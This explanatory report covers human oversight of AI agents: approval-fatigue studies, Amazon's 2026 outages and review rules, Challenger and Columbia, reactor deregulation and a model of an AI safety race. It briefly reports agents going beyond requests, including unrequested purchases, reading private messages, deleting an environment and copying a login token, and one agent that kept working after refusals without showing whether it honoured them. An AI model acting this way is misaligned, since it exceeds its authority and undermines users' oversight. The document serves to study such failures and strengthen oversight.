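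People do much better under other conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. People who were asked to approve each action blocked 60% of these, over four times the rate of Anthropic's testers.

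The tasks differed too much to tell which figure is closer to ordinary use. Yan's participants made only 18 decisions, and each prompt described the action in plain language, including any recipient or amount. They also might have wanted to refuse more than a third of the actions, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among dozens of ordinary ones. Coding work is more like Anthropic's test in this respect, since real dangers are rare.

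Yan also tested two ways of asking less often. In one group, a model approved eight harmless actions and sent the person the other ten, including all seven unrequested ones. These people approved 46% of the unrequested actions, compared with 40% in the group that saw everything, so fewer prompts did not make them stricter. Another group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, choosing "allow," "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules and, when asked, approved 67% of the unrequested actions. People in all three groups felt highly in control, although their protection differed a good deal.

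### Friction that makes people think

Mitchell and colleagues draw nearly the opposite lesson from approval fatigue. They argue that people fail as overseers because developers have designed the task badly, and that taking people out of it will make them worse at it. They write that "oversight degrades the overseer." The argument goes back to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who in 1983 called it an irony of automation that the more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared in the rare emergency when they have to step in.

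They propose what they call strategic friction, which requires people to do some thinking before or while an agent works. Besides having people record their own view before seeing the agent's, they suggest three measures:

- A person can decide whether and when to see the AI's answer, and so keep the option of working without it.
- At important moments, the program can ask a question that a reflexive click cannot answer, such as what assumption the approval rests on.
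- Before a consequential step, the program can require an explicit check and offer several options instead of one recommendation to accept or reject.

Employers could also schedule breaks, rotate people between tasks and have them regularly do the work without AI. They could track whether review times fall while approval rates stay the same, although Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance. They could also plant known errors in an agent's work and give a reviewer who misses them a rest or more training.

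Anthropic also planted an error in its experiment with 1,053 testers. The company took the result as a reason to let a classifier decide, while Mitchell and colleagues would take a missed error as a reason to help the reviewer. They disagree largely about whether people's attention can be restored without burdening users more than they will accept.

The evidence that attention declines is stronger than the evidence that strategic friction restores it. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on automation in many fields, including findings that people who see a machine's answer first tend to agree with it. They also cite early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, a very different task from supervising a coding agent. Their proposals draw on research on decision-making and interface design, and several are new. They report no experiment showing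 that these proposals help people supervising coding agents catch more harmful actions.

They also acknowledge early evidence that users may dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance. This is a serious problem, because in a quarter of sessions users had already bypassed prompts that took only one click. Prompts that require users to give a reason take longer, so if they appeared just as often, even more users would probably switch them off. Such prompts could last only if they were rare.

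Mitchell and colleagues agree with Anthropic that automatic checks should handle whatever needs no judgment, saving people's attention for decisions that do. They differ mainly over what to measure afterward. Anthropic measured dangerous commands stopped and code submitted, while Mitchell and colleagues would also measure whether the person could still take over.

Reid and colleagues use "oversight saturation" to describe agents acting faster and in greater volume than people can check. Like the reviewer with 18 seconds for each action, people under this load begin to trust the agent's output, stop forming their own view and eventually lose the skill to do so. This can happen well before anything visibly goes wrong. Reid and colleagues recommend that people make some decisions themselves to stay in practice. They also recommend testing reviewers by inserting known errors and past near misses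 into the normal workload. Someone with enough time and resources must first work out the right answer for each past case. Comparing the right answers with what reviewers catch under load shows which kinds of failure they miss.

### Would fewer, more informative stops work better?

The 39% rejection rate for plans suggests that users exercise judgment when the question is worth asking. A plan comes up once in a task rather than every few seconds, and it explains in ordinary language what the agent intends to do. The user knows best whether that is what they wanted. By contrast, *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* finds that most prompts in commercial products are a single line with a bare command, the least informative kind.

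Rejecting a plan also settles more than refusing a command, because it rules out a whole approach. One person whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed had refused several of an agent's requests. The agent then stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee could not tell whether it was still respecting the refusals.

But rejecting a plan doesn't necessarily prevent an accident. Developers may reject a plan because it uses the wrong library, does too much or misunderstands the request. There are usually several reasonable ways to write a program, so people will object to many harmless plans. Anthropic did not report how many of the rejected plans were dangerous, so the figure shows that people engage with plans but not that they would notice a harmful step in one.

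A plan can also leave out the harmful step. The deleted branches and the copied login token in Anthropic's log came from choices agents made during the work. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and warn that such shortcuts weaken oversight.

People may also accept the agent's judgment on larger questions without realizing it. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, had 50 professional analysts study a dataset with Claude Code and recommend a policy. The analysis included four points with two defensible choices each, and the researchers randomly assigned which one the agent would favor. The analysts went along with the agent 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned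 the agent. More than half considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's. The study comes from Anthropic's own research program, and its result is unfavorable to the company's product.

These analysts had time, expertise and only a few meaningful decisions to make, the conditions that fewer stops are supposed to create. The experiment shows that even at an informative stop, people may agree with whatever the agent prefers, especially if the agent presents its case first. Having people record their own view beforehand is meant to address this problem. Neither choice was wrong, so the experiment doesn't show that the analysts would have accepted a harmful suggestion.

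Another approach, proposed in *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026), is for an agent to pause only when it lacks necessary information, cannot confirm the current state of a system, or has no clear authority for a major step. An agent told to "give Sarah a bonus," for example, would ask which Sarah, how much and why, and the user would have to supply an answer instead of just clicking "yes." In tests on 144 scenarios with seven model families, this approach blocked 87.5% to 91% of hazardous actions and left 75% to 92% of authorized scenarios usable. The tests did not measure how attentively people answer such questions over a long day.

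Anthropic could test plans the way it tested commands, by adding a harmful step to some of them and comparing the rejection rates. If users reject 39% of ordinary plans and 80% of those with a harmful step, reviewing plans protects them. If they reject only 42% of the harmful plans, users are improving the agent's work but not catching its dangerous mistakes. The best test subjects would be developers working on their own code, preferably late in the day.

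## Amazon's controlled friction after its 2026 outages

In March 2026, Amazon decided to require some of its engineers to get more approvals after its online store failed badly twice in four days. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of the store's underlying software, told staff that Amazon would introduce "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the store. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) quotes the phrase from internal documents that CNBC obtained. Anthropic, by contrast, announced auto mode that month so that people would have fewer actions to approve.

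### The outages of March 2 and March 5

Business Insider reconstructed both outages from internal documents in a March 2026 report. Amazon lost about 120,000 orders in the first, on March 2, and the documents list one of its AI tools as a contributor. The company lost about 6.3 million orders in the second, on March 5, after a single operator made a change without the approval that its procedures required.

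The second outage therefore accounts for 98% of the lost orders. According to the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, the website and app were down for nearly six hours, and customers could not complete purchases or see prices. Amazon blamed a faulty "software code deployment", meaning the release of new code to the live site. The number of lost orders is an estimate, because Amazon can only compare the orders it received with the number it expected. Some customers who could not order probably came back later.

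Amazon publicly described one incident involving an AI tool, presumably the one on March 2, in which an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. A second opinion might not have helped, because a colleague who checked the advice against the same wiki would have approved it. The March 5 change, by contrast, went live without a second opinion.

### Ninety days of extra checks

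Business Insider reported that the new rules covered about 335 critical systems for 90 days. To change one of these systems, engineers had to get two reviewers, document the change, and pass automated rule checks.

Requiring two reviewers addresses the risk of someone making a harmful change alone. But Amazon already required an approval on March 5, and the operator's change went live without it. If each reviewer misses 20% of harmful changes and 5% of changes skip review, 24% of harmful changes reach customers with one reviewer. A second, independent reviewer cuts this to about 9%, but adding more reviewers can't bring it below 5% because they never see the changes that skip review.

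Automated checks can close that gap if the release system runs them and the operator cannot switch them off. A program can block any change that lacks a recorded approval, however urgent the operator thinks it is. It can also enforce other rules engineers have written down, but it would not detect bad advice that breaks none of them.

Documentation lets reviewers check more than the code itself. If the engineer on March 2 had recorded that the change was based on an AI tool's reading of a wiki page, a reviewer could have checked the page's age. A record of recent changes also helps engineers find and undo the one that broke the site. On March 5 Amazon lost about a million orders an hour on average, so finding the cause half an hour sooner could have saved about half a million orders. For the same reason, engineers should not have to wait for two reviewers before restoring an earlier working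 version.

None of these checks limits the damage once a bad change is live. Amazon attributed the AI-related incident partly to systems that let one team's error spread too far. Engineers can reduce that spread by releasing a change to a small share of customers first. If a change as bad as the one on March 5 reached 1% of customers and engineers withdrew it after ten minutes, Amazon would lose about 1,750 orders.

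The rules applied to 335 critical systems, whether a person or an AI had written the code. A rule covering only AI-assisted changes would have missed the March 5 outage if, as Amazon says, the operator had not used AI. Such a rule would also give engineers a reason to hide their use of AI. Someone would have to decide whether asking a chatbot one question makes a change "AI-assisted", which is much harder than keeping a list of systems.

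The extra reviewing may be a small burden compared with an outage. If each system received ten changes a week and each second review took half an hour (both figures are invented), Amazon would need about 1,675 hours of reviewing a week, the full-time work of about 42 engineers. Over 90 days, that is about 21,500 hours, so preventing one outage like that of March 5 would save nearly 300 orders per hour of review. This estimate leaves out losses from delaying useful changes, which could exceed the cost of the reviewers' time.

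### The dispute over AI's part

The public argument was mostly about AI, so it focused on the smaller outage. The Financial Times had seen a briefing note for a March 10 staff meeting. The note described a "trend of incidents" in recent months with a "high blast radius", meaning each failure affected many systems or customers. It listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors, along with new uses of AI for which Amazon had not yet fully established safeguards.

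The newspaper also reported, citing the note, that junior and mid-level engineers needed a more senior engineer to approve any AI-assisted change. One circulated version of its article says engineers "will now require" this approval, which describes a new rule, while the other omits "will now" and could describe an existing practice. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* presented the approval as a new requirement specifically for AI-generated code.

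Amazon denied that junior and mid-level engineers need senior approval for AI-assisted changes, according to Rogelberg (2026) in *‘Proceed with caution’*. In its own statement, Amazon denied introducing "new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools". It added that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code.

Some of these claims are compatible. An engineer who follows an AI tool's advice and types the change by hand has made an AI-assisted change without any AI-written code. Amazon's denial of new approval rules for engineers who use AI is also consistent with the two-reviewer rule, which applied to everyone who changed a critical system. But the claims about the rule requiring senior approval directly contradict each other. The evidence for that rule is one newspaper's account of an unpublished note. Amazon denies the rule,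 and Business Insider's description of the 90-day rules supports a broader measure.

The two sides were also describing different periods. Amazon counted outages over about a week, whereas the note described a pattern that, according to Roytburg, went back to the third quarter of 2025. Roytburg also says that somebody deleted the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting, and that the Financial Times saw both versions. The first version shows that someone preparing the meeting thought AI had contributed to the pattern. The deletion could mean that colleagues thought the claim was wrong or embarrassing.

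It is harder to accept Amazon's statement that the cause of its one AI-related incident was "unrelated to AI". By Amazon's own account, the AI tool gave bad advice, an engineer acted on it, and the company's systems let the error spread. Either better advice or a more skeptical engineer would have prevented the incident.

A similar disagreement followed an earlier incident at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud computing business. The Financial Times reported that in December 2025 engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, make changes to a cost calculator for customers. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", which interrupted the service for 13 hours. Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls and argued that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. It still made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. If the cause was excessive access,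 reducing that access would be a more direct remedy than having a colleague approve its use.

### After the 90 days

If the rules began soon after the March meeting, they were due to end in June. By early December 2026, Amazon had not said publicly whether it had ended, extended or replaced them, and had published no figures on whether outages had become less common. Statements by its executives and engineers in the meantime indicate which approach the company favored, but not what happened to the 335 systems.

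In June, Swami Sivasubramanian, who runs the AWS division that builds AI agents, described a move toward automatic testing. GeekWire reported that Amazon was pushing to run tests as code is written, so that agents could check their own work before it reached customers. This could replace some human review, but an agent working from an outdated wiki might repeat the same mistake in its code and its tests. Sivasubramanian was also worried about delay, and said waiting four or five days for an executive's approval could add as much as 10% to a team's schedule.

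Faster teams also create more work for human reviewers. Sivasubramanian put the median productivity gain at 4.5 times for Amazon teams that had reorganized their work around AI. If such a team made 4.5 times as many changes and each needed two reviewers instead of one, it would need nine times as much reviewing. Amazon had also cut about 30,000 corporate jobs since late 2025. Several of its engineers told the Financial Times that the cuts had left their units with more urgent incidents each day, which Amazon disputes.

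Amazon's senior technical staff expressed different views of human review. *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* (Hembree, 2026) reports that the company's top security engineer considered human approval of AI actions unreliable because people are inconsistent, the problem behind approval fatigue. In July, Werner Vogels, Amazon's chief technology officer, told Fortune (2026) that reviewing code mattered more than ever. Both could be right, since approving a stream of small actions is a different job from studying one finished change. The 90-day rules relied on reviewers to study finished changes, but reviewers with nine times the work might begin to treat each change as one more small action to approve.

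In October, Amazon revised its guidelines for software engineers. *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026) says that engineers should be judged by long-term results for customers, and calls counts of AI use, code changes and reviews "deeply flawed" measures. *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026) summarizes the warning that using more AI does not necessarily mean doing better work. Judging engineers by these counts rewards them for avoiding friction, because waiting for a second reviewer lowers their count of code changes and approving quickly raises their count of reviews.

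The incentives are still mixed. Terkowitz adds that, for now, the flawed measures correlate well with results. Neely (2026), in *A finding, not a failing (Amazon)*, points out that the memo invites engineers to report where AI does not help, but also recommends watching the 10% of teams or engineers who use it least. An engineer who rejects an AI tool's advice for good reasons could fall into that group.

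AWS still took pride in its speed. In November, Bishop (2026) reported in *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* that a team called Velocity Labs took an open-source AI model from concept to public release in less than a week. This does not show that Amazon had dropped its checks on the store, since a new model can fail without stopping customers from buying things.

### What would show whether outages fell

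Public outage trackers cannot settle the question. In mid-November, the latest Amazon incident listed on Outage.Report's *Is Amazon down?* was from October 2025, so the tracker had missed the March 5 outage. Shoppers reported trouble again on November 27, Black Friday. International Business Times' *Amazon Down On Black Friday?* (2026) cites a tracker with 1,452 reports in an hour, compared with a usual 62. As of that morning, Amazon had not explained the reports, and heavy traffic can slow pages enough to cause such a jump without any faulty change.

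Even a spring without major outages would have been weak evidence that the new rules worked. If an outage as large as the one on March 5 normally happens once a year, 78% of 90-day periods would pass without one even if the rules had no effect. Amazon also began the reset after a week with four serious incidents, so the following weeks would probably have had fewer incidents without it.

Smaller incidents are common enough to be more informative. Amazon would need to publish the number of changes made to the 335 systems before, during and after the reset, and how many smaller incidents followed those changes. If incidents fell by half because engineers made half as many changes, the slowdown reduced the harm but reviewers did not catch more problems. Comparing these systems with similar ones not covered by the rules would help separate the effect of the reset from that of other improvements.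 Applying the rules to a random half of the systems a month before the other half would have given the best evidence, but few managers would leave half their critical systems without new protection after losing 6.3 million orders.

Amazon could also count how many harmful changes the second reviewer stopped after the first had approved them, and how often engineers bypassed the rules. It could then tell which checks were worth keeping.

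### When a temporary check should end

An end date makes friction easier to accept, because engineers know that the delays will stop. It also gives a company time to build automatic checks without first proving that the manual ones work. But the risk may be no lower on the ninetieth day, and engineers may hold back difficult changes until the extra reviews end. If each of the 335 systems had two such changes waiting, 670 would arrive just as the reviews stopped.

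A company could instead set a condition for ending the extra review. After March 5, the condition could be that the release system refuses any change nobody has approved, which an engineer can test by trying to release a harmless change without approval. It is harder to set such a condition for the March 2 error, because no single test can show that every page an AI tool might read is up to date.

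## The space shuttle and deregulated nuclear plants: does pressure to produce remove safeguards?

Amazon gave its extra reviews an end date, but a safeguard can also disappear without anyone deciding to remove it. In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), the industrial safety researcher Jens Rasmussen describes how ordinary efforts to save money and work can gradually weaken safeguards until an accident happens. The history of the space shuttle fits his model closely. American nuclear reactors fit it less well, because they seem to have become no less safe after they were sold and began operating in competitive markets. The difference depends largely on who pays when something fails.

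### How work drifts toward the limit of safety

Rasmussen pictures the possible ways of doing a job as a space with three boundaries: financial failure, a workload that people will not accept, and the limit of safe operation. Managers push work away from financial failure by demanding efficiency, and workers push it away from overload by finding easier methods. Both pushes move work toward the limit of safe operation. People also keep trying small variations, which Rasmussen compares to the random motion of gas molecules, so they find cheaper and easier methods without planning to take a risk.

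People often can't tell how close they are to the limit. Hazardous plants have several layers of defense, so leaving one out usually has no visible effect. Suppose the three reviewers from earlier, who each independently miss 20% of harmful actions, face 10 harmful actions in a year. With all three reviewers, there is a 92% chance that none gets through. If a manager drops one reviewer, the chance is still 66%, so the company will probably see a year of savings and no harm. If a second manager then drops another reviewer, believing that two others remain, the chance falls to 11%. Whether one person's shortcut is safe depends on the shortcuts others have already taken.

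Rasmussen found this pattern in the 1987 capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge, Belgium. The shipyard had added heavy equipment, truck companies routinely overloaded their vehicles, and the ferry carried too many passengers. Its managers had put the crew under time pressure and moved the ship to a port that required a different docking procedure. Each decision-maker was trying to save money or time in one part of the business, and none could see the whole operation. Rasmussen thought that if one slip had not caused such an accident, another would have later.

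He expected little lasting benefit from safety campaigns, which help only while somebody keeps countering the pressure to save. Wider safety margins may not last either, because people adapt to them. He preferred to make the limit visible and let people practice working near it. A company could count the harmful actions that only one of the three reviewers caught, and managers could treat a rising count as a warning before any harmful action got through.

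Rasmussen drew the model largely from accidents, which is a weakness because accidents do not show how often organizations under pressure stop before they have one. He also attributed the drift to an "aggressive, competitive environment", yet one of his examples was Chernobyl, a state-owned plant in a planned economy, so something other than commercial competition must be able to produce the same pressure.

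The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the 1986 loss of the shuttle *Challenger*, described a process she called the "normalization of deviance." People break a design rule, nothing bad happens, and they come to regard the violation as normal. In Rasmussen's terms, the real limit stays where it was, but people come to believe it is farther away. Each success then seems to justify a slightly larger violation.

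A run of successes is weaker evidence of safety than it feels. The shuttle program completed 24 flights before losing *Challenger* on the 25th. If every launch had a 2% chance of disaster, the chance of 24 safe launches in a row would still be 62%.

### Challenger and the reversed burden of proof

Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint in the shuttle's booster rockets. Hot gas was never supposed to reach them, but on several flights it did. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that NASA and the booster's manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, first overlooked the flaw in the joint, then did not fix it, and eventually accepted it as a risk of flying. From December 1982, NASA classified the seal as a part without a backup, whose failure could destroy the shuttle. In 1985, after hot gas damaged the second O-ring in a joint on one flight, NASA imposed a formal constraint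 on further launches. Lawrence Mulloy, the manager of the booster project, then waived it six times in a row. The commission found that the senior officials responsible for the launch knew about neither the constraint nor the waivers.

On the evening of January 27, 1986, forecasters expected about 26°F at launch the next morning. Thiokol's engineers feared the cold would stiffen the O-rings and slow their sealing. In a conference call with NASA, they recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F, the coldest they had been on any earlier flight. That flight had left much more black soot between the O-rings than the others. NASA's managers pointed out that a launch at 75°F had also left soot. When they asked the engineer Roger Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he could not. He had been trying to get the necessary data since October.

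George Hardy, a senior NASA engineer, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation, but that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was inventing a new temperature rule on the eve of a launch, and asked whether he was supposed to wait until April. Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about 30. Two engineers kept arguing against the launch, and by Boisjoly's account no engineer argued for it. A senior manager then told Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol reversed its recommendation, and nobody spoke up when a NASA manager asked whether anyone on the call disagreed.

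Lund later told the Commission that Thiokol had always had to prove to NASA that it was ready to fly. That evening the roles switched without his noticing, and he tried to prove that the motor would fail. "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work," he testified. Hardly anyone could have met that standard. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, pointed out that five of the joints held the next day, so any proof that all of them would fail would have been wrong.

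Reversing the burden of proof changes the decision even though the evidence stays the same. Suppose the data suggest a 10% chance of disaster, so nobody can prove the launch either safe or unsafe. The usual rule requires proof of safety and keeps the shuttle on the ground, but it flies if the rule is reversed to require proof of danger. NASA seems to have made the same reversal a few hours later, when Rockwell, which built the orbiter, said it could not assure a safe flight with so much ice on the launch pad. The ice did not cause the accident, and the Commission found Rockwell's advice ambiguous, but it criticized NASA for appearing to demand proof of danger.

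The objection also never reached the two most senior officials in the launch decision. Early that morning, Mulloy told the director of his center that Thiokol had raised a concern about the cold and that it had been resolved. *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people aboard. The Commission thought it highly unlikely that the two senior officials would have launched had they known all the facts.

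Witnesses disagreed about how much the schedule mattered that night. Boisjoly felt that Thiokol's managers were under great pressure to launch, while one of them said NASA's remarks had made little difference to him. The longer-term pressure is less in doubt, since the Commission found that the nation's dependence on the shuttle had created "relentless pressure" to fly more often.

### Columbia and the shrinking of the checks

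NASA added safety offices and procedures after *Challenger*, then gradually dropped many of them. On February 1, 2003, the shuttle *Columbia* broke apart on its return to Earth, killing another seven people. A piece of insulating foam from the fuel tank had struck its wing 81.9 seconds after launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003) attributes the accident to budgets and management as well as the foam.

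By 1991, some people at NASA thought the agency had overreacted to *Challenger* and built a bloated system of safety inspections. Over the following decade, the shuttle program's budget lost about 40% of its purchasing power. The table shows how many people worked on the program.

| Shuttle workforce | 1993 | 2002 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractors' employees | 26,310 | 15,744 | −40% |
| NASA's own employees | 3,781 | 1,718 | −55% |
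| – of these, at the launch site | 1,373 | 615 | −55% |
| – of these, at headquarters | 120 | 12 | −90% |
| Total | 30,091 | 17,462 | −42% |

The number of NASA employees, whose work included checking the contractors, fell faster than the number of contractor employees. In 1995 José Garcia, a senior engineer at the launch site, warned President Clinton about this loss in a letter. Two engineering teams, one from NASA and one from the contractor, had traditionally checked each other's preparations for a flight. Garcia called this expensive but effective, and said NASA was deleting its "checks and balances" to save money. By contrast, an advisory report that year had described the shuttle as "a mature and reliable system" and recommended cutting back the safety organization "without reducing safety."

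A 1994 review found that NASA had made its early cuts mainly through greater efficiency. As in Rasmussen's model, nobody could easily see where useful savings ended and dangerous ones began. By 2000, NASA had concluded that the cuts had gone too far, and it announced that it would hire several hundred people.

The remaining safety officials depended on the managers they were supposed to check. The shuttle program bought safety services from NASA's centers, so its budget determined how much checking it received. One safety official held several positions at once and had to independently assess his own activities. NASA told investigators that any employee could stop an operation, as a sailor can on an aircraft carrier, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *The Accident's Organizational Causes* reports that this was not true in practice.

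Meanwhile, NASA had promised to launch a section of the International Space Station on February 19, 2004. By late summer 2002, delays meant that it had to prepare ten flights in less than 16 months to meet that date. Managers received a screen saver that counted down to the launch. They cut back some testing, ran more tasks in parallel and had people work over the winter holidays. Senior managers denied that there was undue pressure, but employees disagreed, and the Board found that the evidence supported the employees.

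NASA came to accept foam loss as it had accepted damage to the O-rings. The original design requirements did not allow the tank to shed debris, but debris struck the shuttle on every flight, and engineers came to treat repairing the damage as routine maintenance. In October 2002 a large piece of foam hit one of the boosters. Managers classified this loss as less serious than earlier ones of the same kind and postponed the deadline for a remedy until after *Columbia*'s flight. When engineers later asked for pictures of *Columbia* in orbit, managers canceled one request for bypassing the proper channels and told another group to demonstrate a "mandatory need", even though the engineers needed the pictures to find out how bad the damage was. The manager leading the mission team was also responsible for preparing a later flight, which a long investigation could have delayed.

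It is hard to say how much the cuts contributed. The tank had been shedding foam since long before the 1990s, so the cuts did not cause the shedding, but they left fewer independent people to question it. Two losses in 113 flights are too few to tell whether the risk had risen. If the risk of losing a shuttle had been a constant 2% per flight, the program would have had about a 17% chance of safely completing the 87 flights between the two accidents. The best evidence for the drift is therefore the record of decisions about foam, safety staff and deadlines.

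No competitor could take NASA's customers by flying shuttles more cheaply. The pressure came from the White House, Congress, and the space station program, which shared a budget with the shuttle and repeatedly overspent. The Board blamed part of this pressure on the end of rivalry with the Soviet Union, because that rivalry had persuaded politicians to pay for spaceflight. Rivalry can therefore increase the money available for safeguards as well as reduce it.

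Other government programs protected their checks better. In the US Navy's nuclear propulsion program, only the people who set technical requirements can waive them, and they do not answer to the managers responsible for cost and schedule. If nobody dissents from a decision, the managers must examine it critically themselves. The Navy had run its reactors for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. The Air Force pays an independent organization, the Aerospace Corporation, to verify that its unmanned rockets are ready. About 2.9% of those launches failed, compared with 14.6% of commercial ones, according to an Aerospace Corporation briefing. Independent checking probably explains only part of the gap, because the rockets and budgets may also have differed.

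### What happened when reactors were put on the market

For about four decades, regulated utilities owned all of America's nuclear reactors. Regulators let them earn a return on investment that depended little on how well the reactors ran. Starting in the late 1990s, many states opened their electricity markets to competition, and utilities sold 48 of the country's 103 reactors to companies that had to sell power at market prices. Critics feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money, much as Rasmussen's model predicts.

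In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014), Catherine Hausman, an economist at the University of Michigan, compared changes at the reactors that were sold with changes over the same years at those that were not. This method removes improvements that all reactors shared, such as better equipment. To use invented numbers, if unplanned shutdowns fell from 1.0 to 0.5 a year at the sold reactors and from 1.0 to 0.7 at the others, the estimated effect of the sales would be a reduction of 0.2 a year. Hausman found that safety improved on various measures after the sales, while the reactors also produced more electricity. Her summary for general readers, *Despite previous worries, evidence suggests that nuclear safety is no worse* (2014), concludes more cautiously that safety did not get worse and may have improved.

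Her explanation is that managers in a competitive market have their own reasons to avoid safety incidents. A reactor that shuts down unexpectedly can't sell electricity. At an assumed price of $40 per megawatt-hour, a 1,000-megawatt reactor loses $960,000 in revenue each day it is idle. Maintenance that prevents a few such days can pay for itself, even if the owner cares only about profit.

Researchers dispute the size of the improvement. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, reexamined the effect on unplanned emergency shutdowns, a main measure of reactor safety. After correcting what they considered problems in the data and methods, they found a much smaller effect, which was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) responded to their criticisms in *Comment*. Even in Lei and Tsai's analysis, these data give no sign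 that competition made shutdowns more frequent.

The comparison has other limits. Few utilities had owned more than one or two reactors, and the sales brought many reactors under the same owners. Greater experience could have improved safety, whatever effect market prices had. An owner can also reduce unplanned shutdowns by keeping a reactor running when a more cautious operator would stop it. Most important, shutdowns are the failures that cost an owner money, and severe accidents are too rare for this kind of study to measure. If the probability of a severe accident doubled from one to two in 10,000 reactor-years, 48 reactors running for ten years would average about 0.1 severe accidents instead of 0.05, a difference too small to detect.

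Airlines are a similar case. The United States stopped controlling their fares and routes after a 1978 law but continued to regulate safety. Some had feared that competition would make flying less safe, but accident rates kept falling, although better aircraft and navigation could have hidden a smaller harmful effect. In either industry, safety could still suffer at a company that runs short of money. Hausman noted in 2014 that some aging reactors might struggle to stay profitable in the longer run.

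### Who pays for the accident

Pressure to save money tends to remove safeguards that cost a company more than they save it, and to preserve the others. Suppose a safeguard costs a company $3 million a year and cuts the yearly risk of an accident from 2% to 1%. An accident costs society $1,000 million, of which the company bears $200 million. On average, the safeguard saves society $10 million a year, but it saves the company only $2 million. The company therefore gains $1 million a year by dropping it, while society as a whole loses $7 million.

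A company that thinks only of its own profit keeps the safeguard if

reduction in risk × company's share of the loss + other savings > cost of the safeguard.

With these figures and no other savings, the company has to bear more than 300 of the loss. The table applies the rule to several situations.

| Situation | Yearly saving the company expects | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Bears 200 of the loss | 2 | Drops it |
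| Bears 400 | 4 | Keeps it |
| Bears 400, but thinks the risk falls by only half a percentage point | 2 | Drops it |
| Bears 200, and the safeguard also prevents outages worth 1.5 a year | 3.5 | Keeps it |
| Bears 200, with a 10% yearly chance of a fine of 20 if the safeguard is missing | 4 | Keeps it |

The third row is a numerical example of the normalization of deviance. The company bears enough of the loss for the safeguard to pay for itself, but after a run of good years it believes the danger is small. The outage row matches Hausman's explanation for the reactors.

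A monopoly that can pass its costs on to customers may keep a safeguard that loses money, perhaps because its engineers want it. A company with cheaper rivals has more trouble doing so, unless customers can see the difference in safety and will pay for it. But outages also hurt a company more when it earns money only from what it sells. Competition therefore probably strengthens safeguards against frequent failures that interrupt the company's own business, and weakens safeguards against rare accidents that mostly hurt other people.

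Pressure to produce can lead a company to drop even a safeguard that pays for itself. A company that bears 400 of the loss saves 30 over ten years by dropping the safeguard, but its chance of avoiding an accident in that time falls from 90% to 82%. On average, dropping the safeguard loses money, but in most decades the careless company has lower costs and can undercut a careful rival, which may go out of business before the accident happens.

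Making companies liable for more of the harm corrects their incentives only if they can pay. A company worth 200 cannot lose 400, and US law also limits what reactor owners owe after a nuclear accident. Compulsory insurance could help if insurers can tell which companies have the safeguard. If insurers charge companies without it 4 more a year, those companies see the cost of omitting it every year. A rule that requires the safeguard of all competitors raises everyone's costs by 3, so being careful puts no company at a disadvantage. Inspectors then have to check that the safeguard is in place, and like NASA's safety officials, they need funding that doesn't depend on those they inspect.

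The same reasoning applies to companies that use agents. Amazon bore much of the cost of its March outages in lost sales, so it had a reason to add reviewers without a regulator requiring them. A company would have less reason to add them if its agents' mistakes mainly harmed strangers, as when the simulated consultancy advised a bank to target low-income borrowers. AI developers deciding whether to delay a release face this problem on a larger scale.

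## AI developers that delay releases while rivals compete

A company tends to drop a safeguard that does it more harm than good, and for an AI developer the harm includes lost time. While one developer spends a month testing a model, a rival can release a better one. OpenAI and Anthropic both raise this concern in their safety policies, yet both held back models in the autumn of 2026.

### A model of the race

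*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between AI teams that can gain speed by taking risks. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. A team doesn't care who wins when e is 0, and regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster when e is 1. The number µ reflects how much skill matters compared with risk-taking, so cutting safety is the main way to get ahead when µ is small.

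The simplest case has teams that know nobody's capability, including their own. Suppose they have all settled on the same safety level, and one considers lowering its own by a small amount ε. This raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning is worth se more to it than letting a rival win. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and on those occasions it now runs an extra risk of ε. The gain and the loss balance when

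se/µ = 1/n, or s = µ/(en).

If this value exceeds 1, the teams take full precautions. Otherwise, doubling the number of teams halves the safety level, because a team with many rivals probably wouldn't win anyway and so has little to lose by taking risks.

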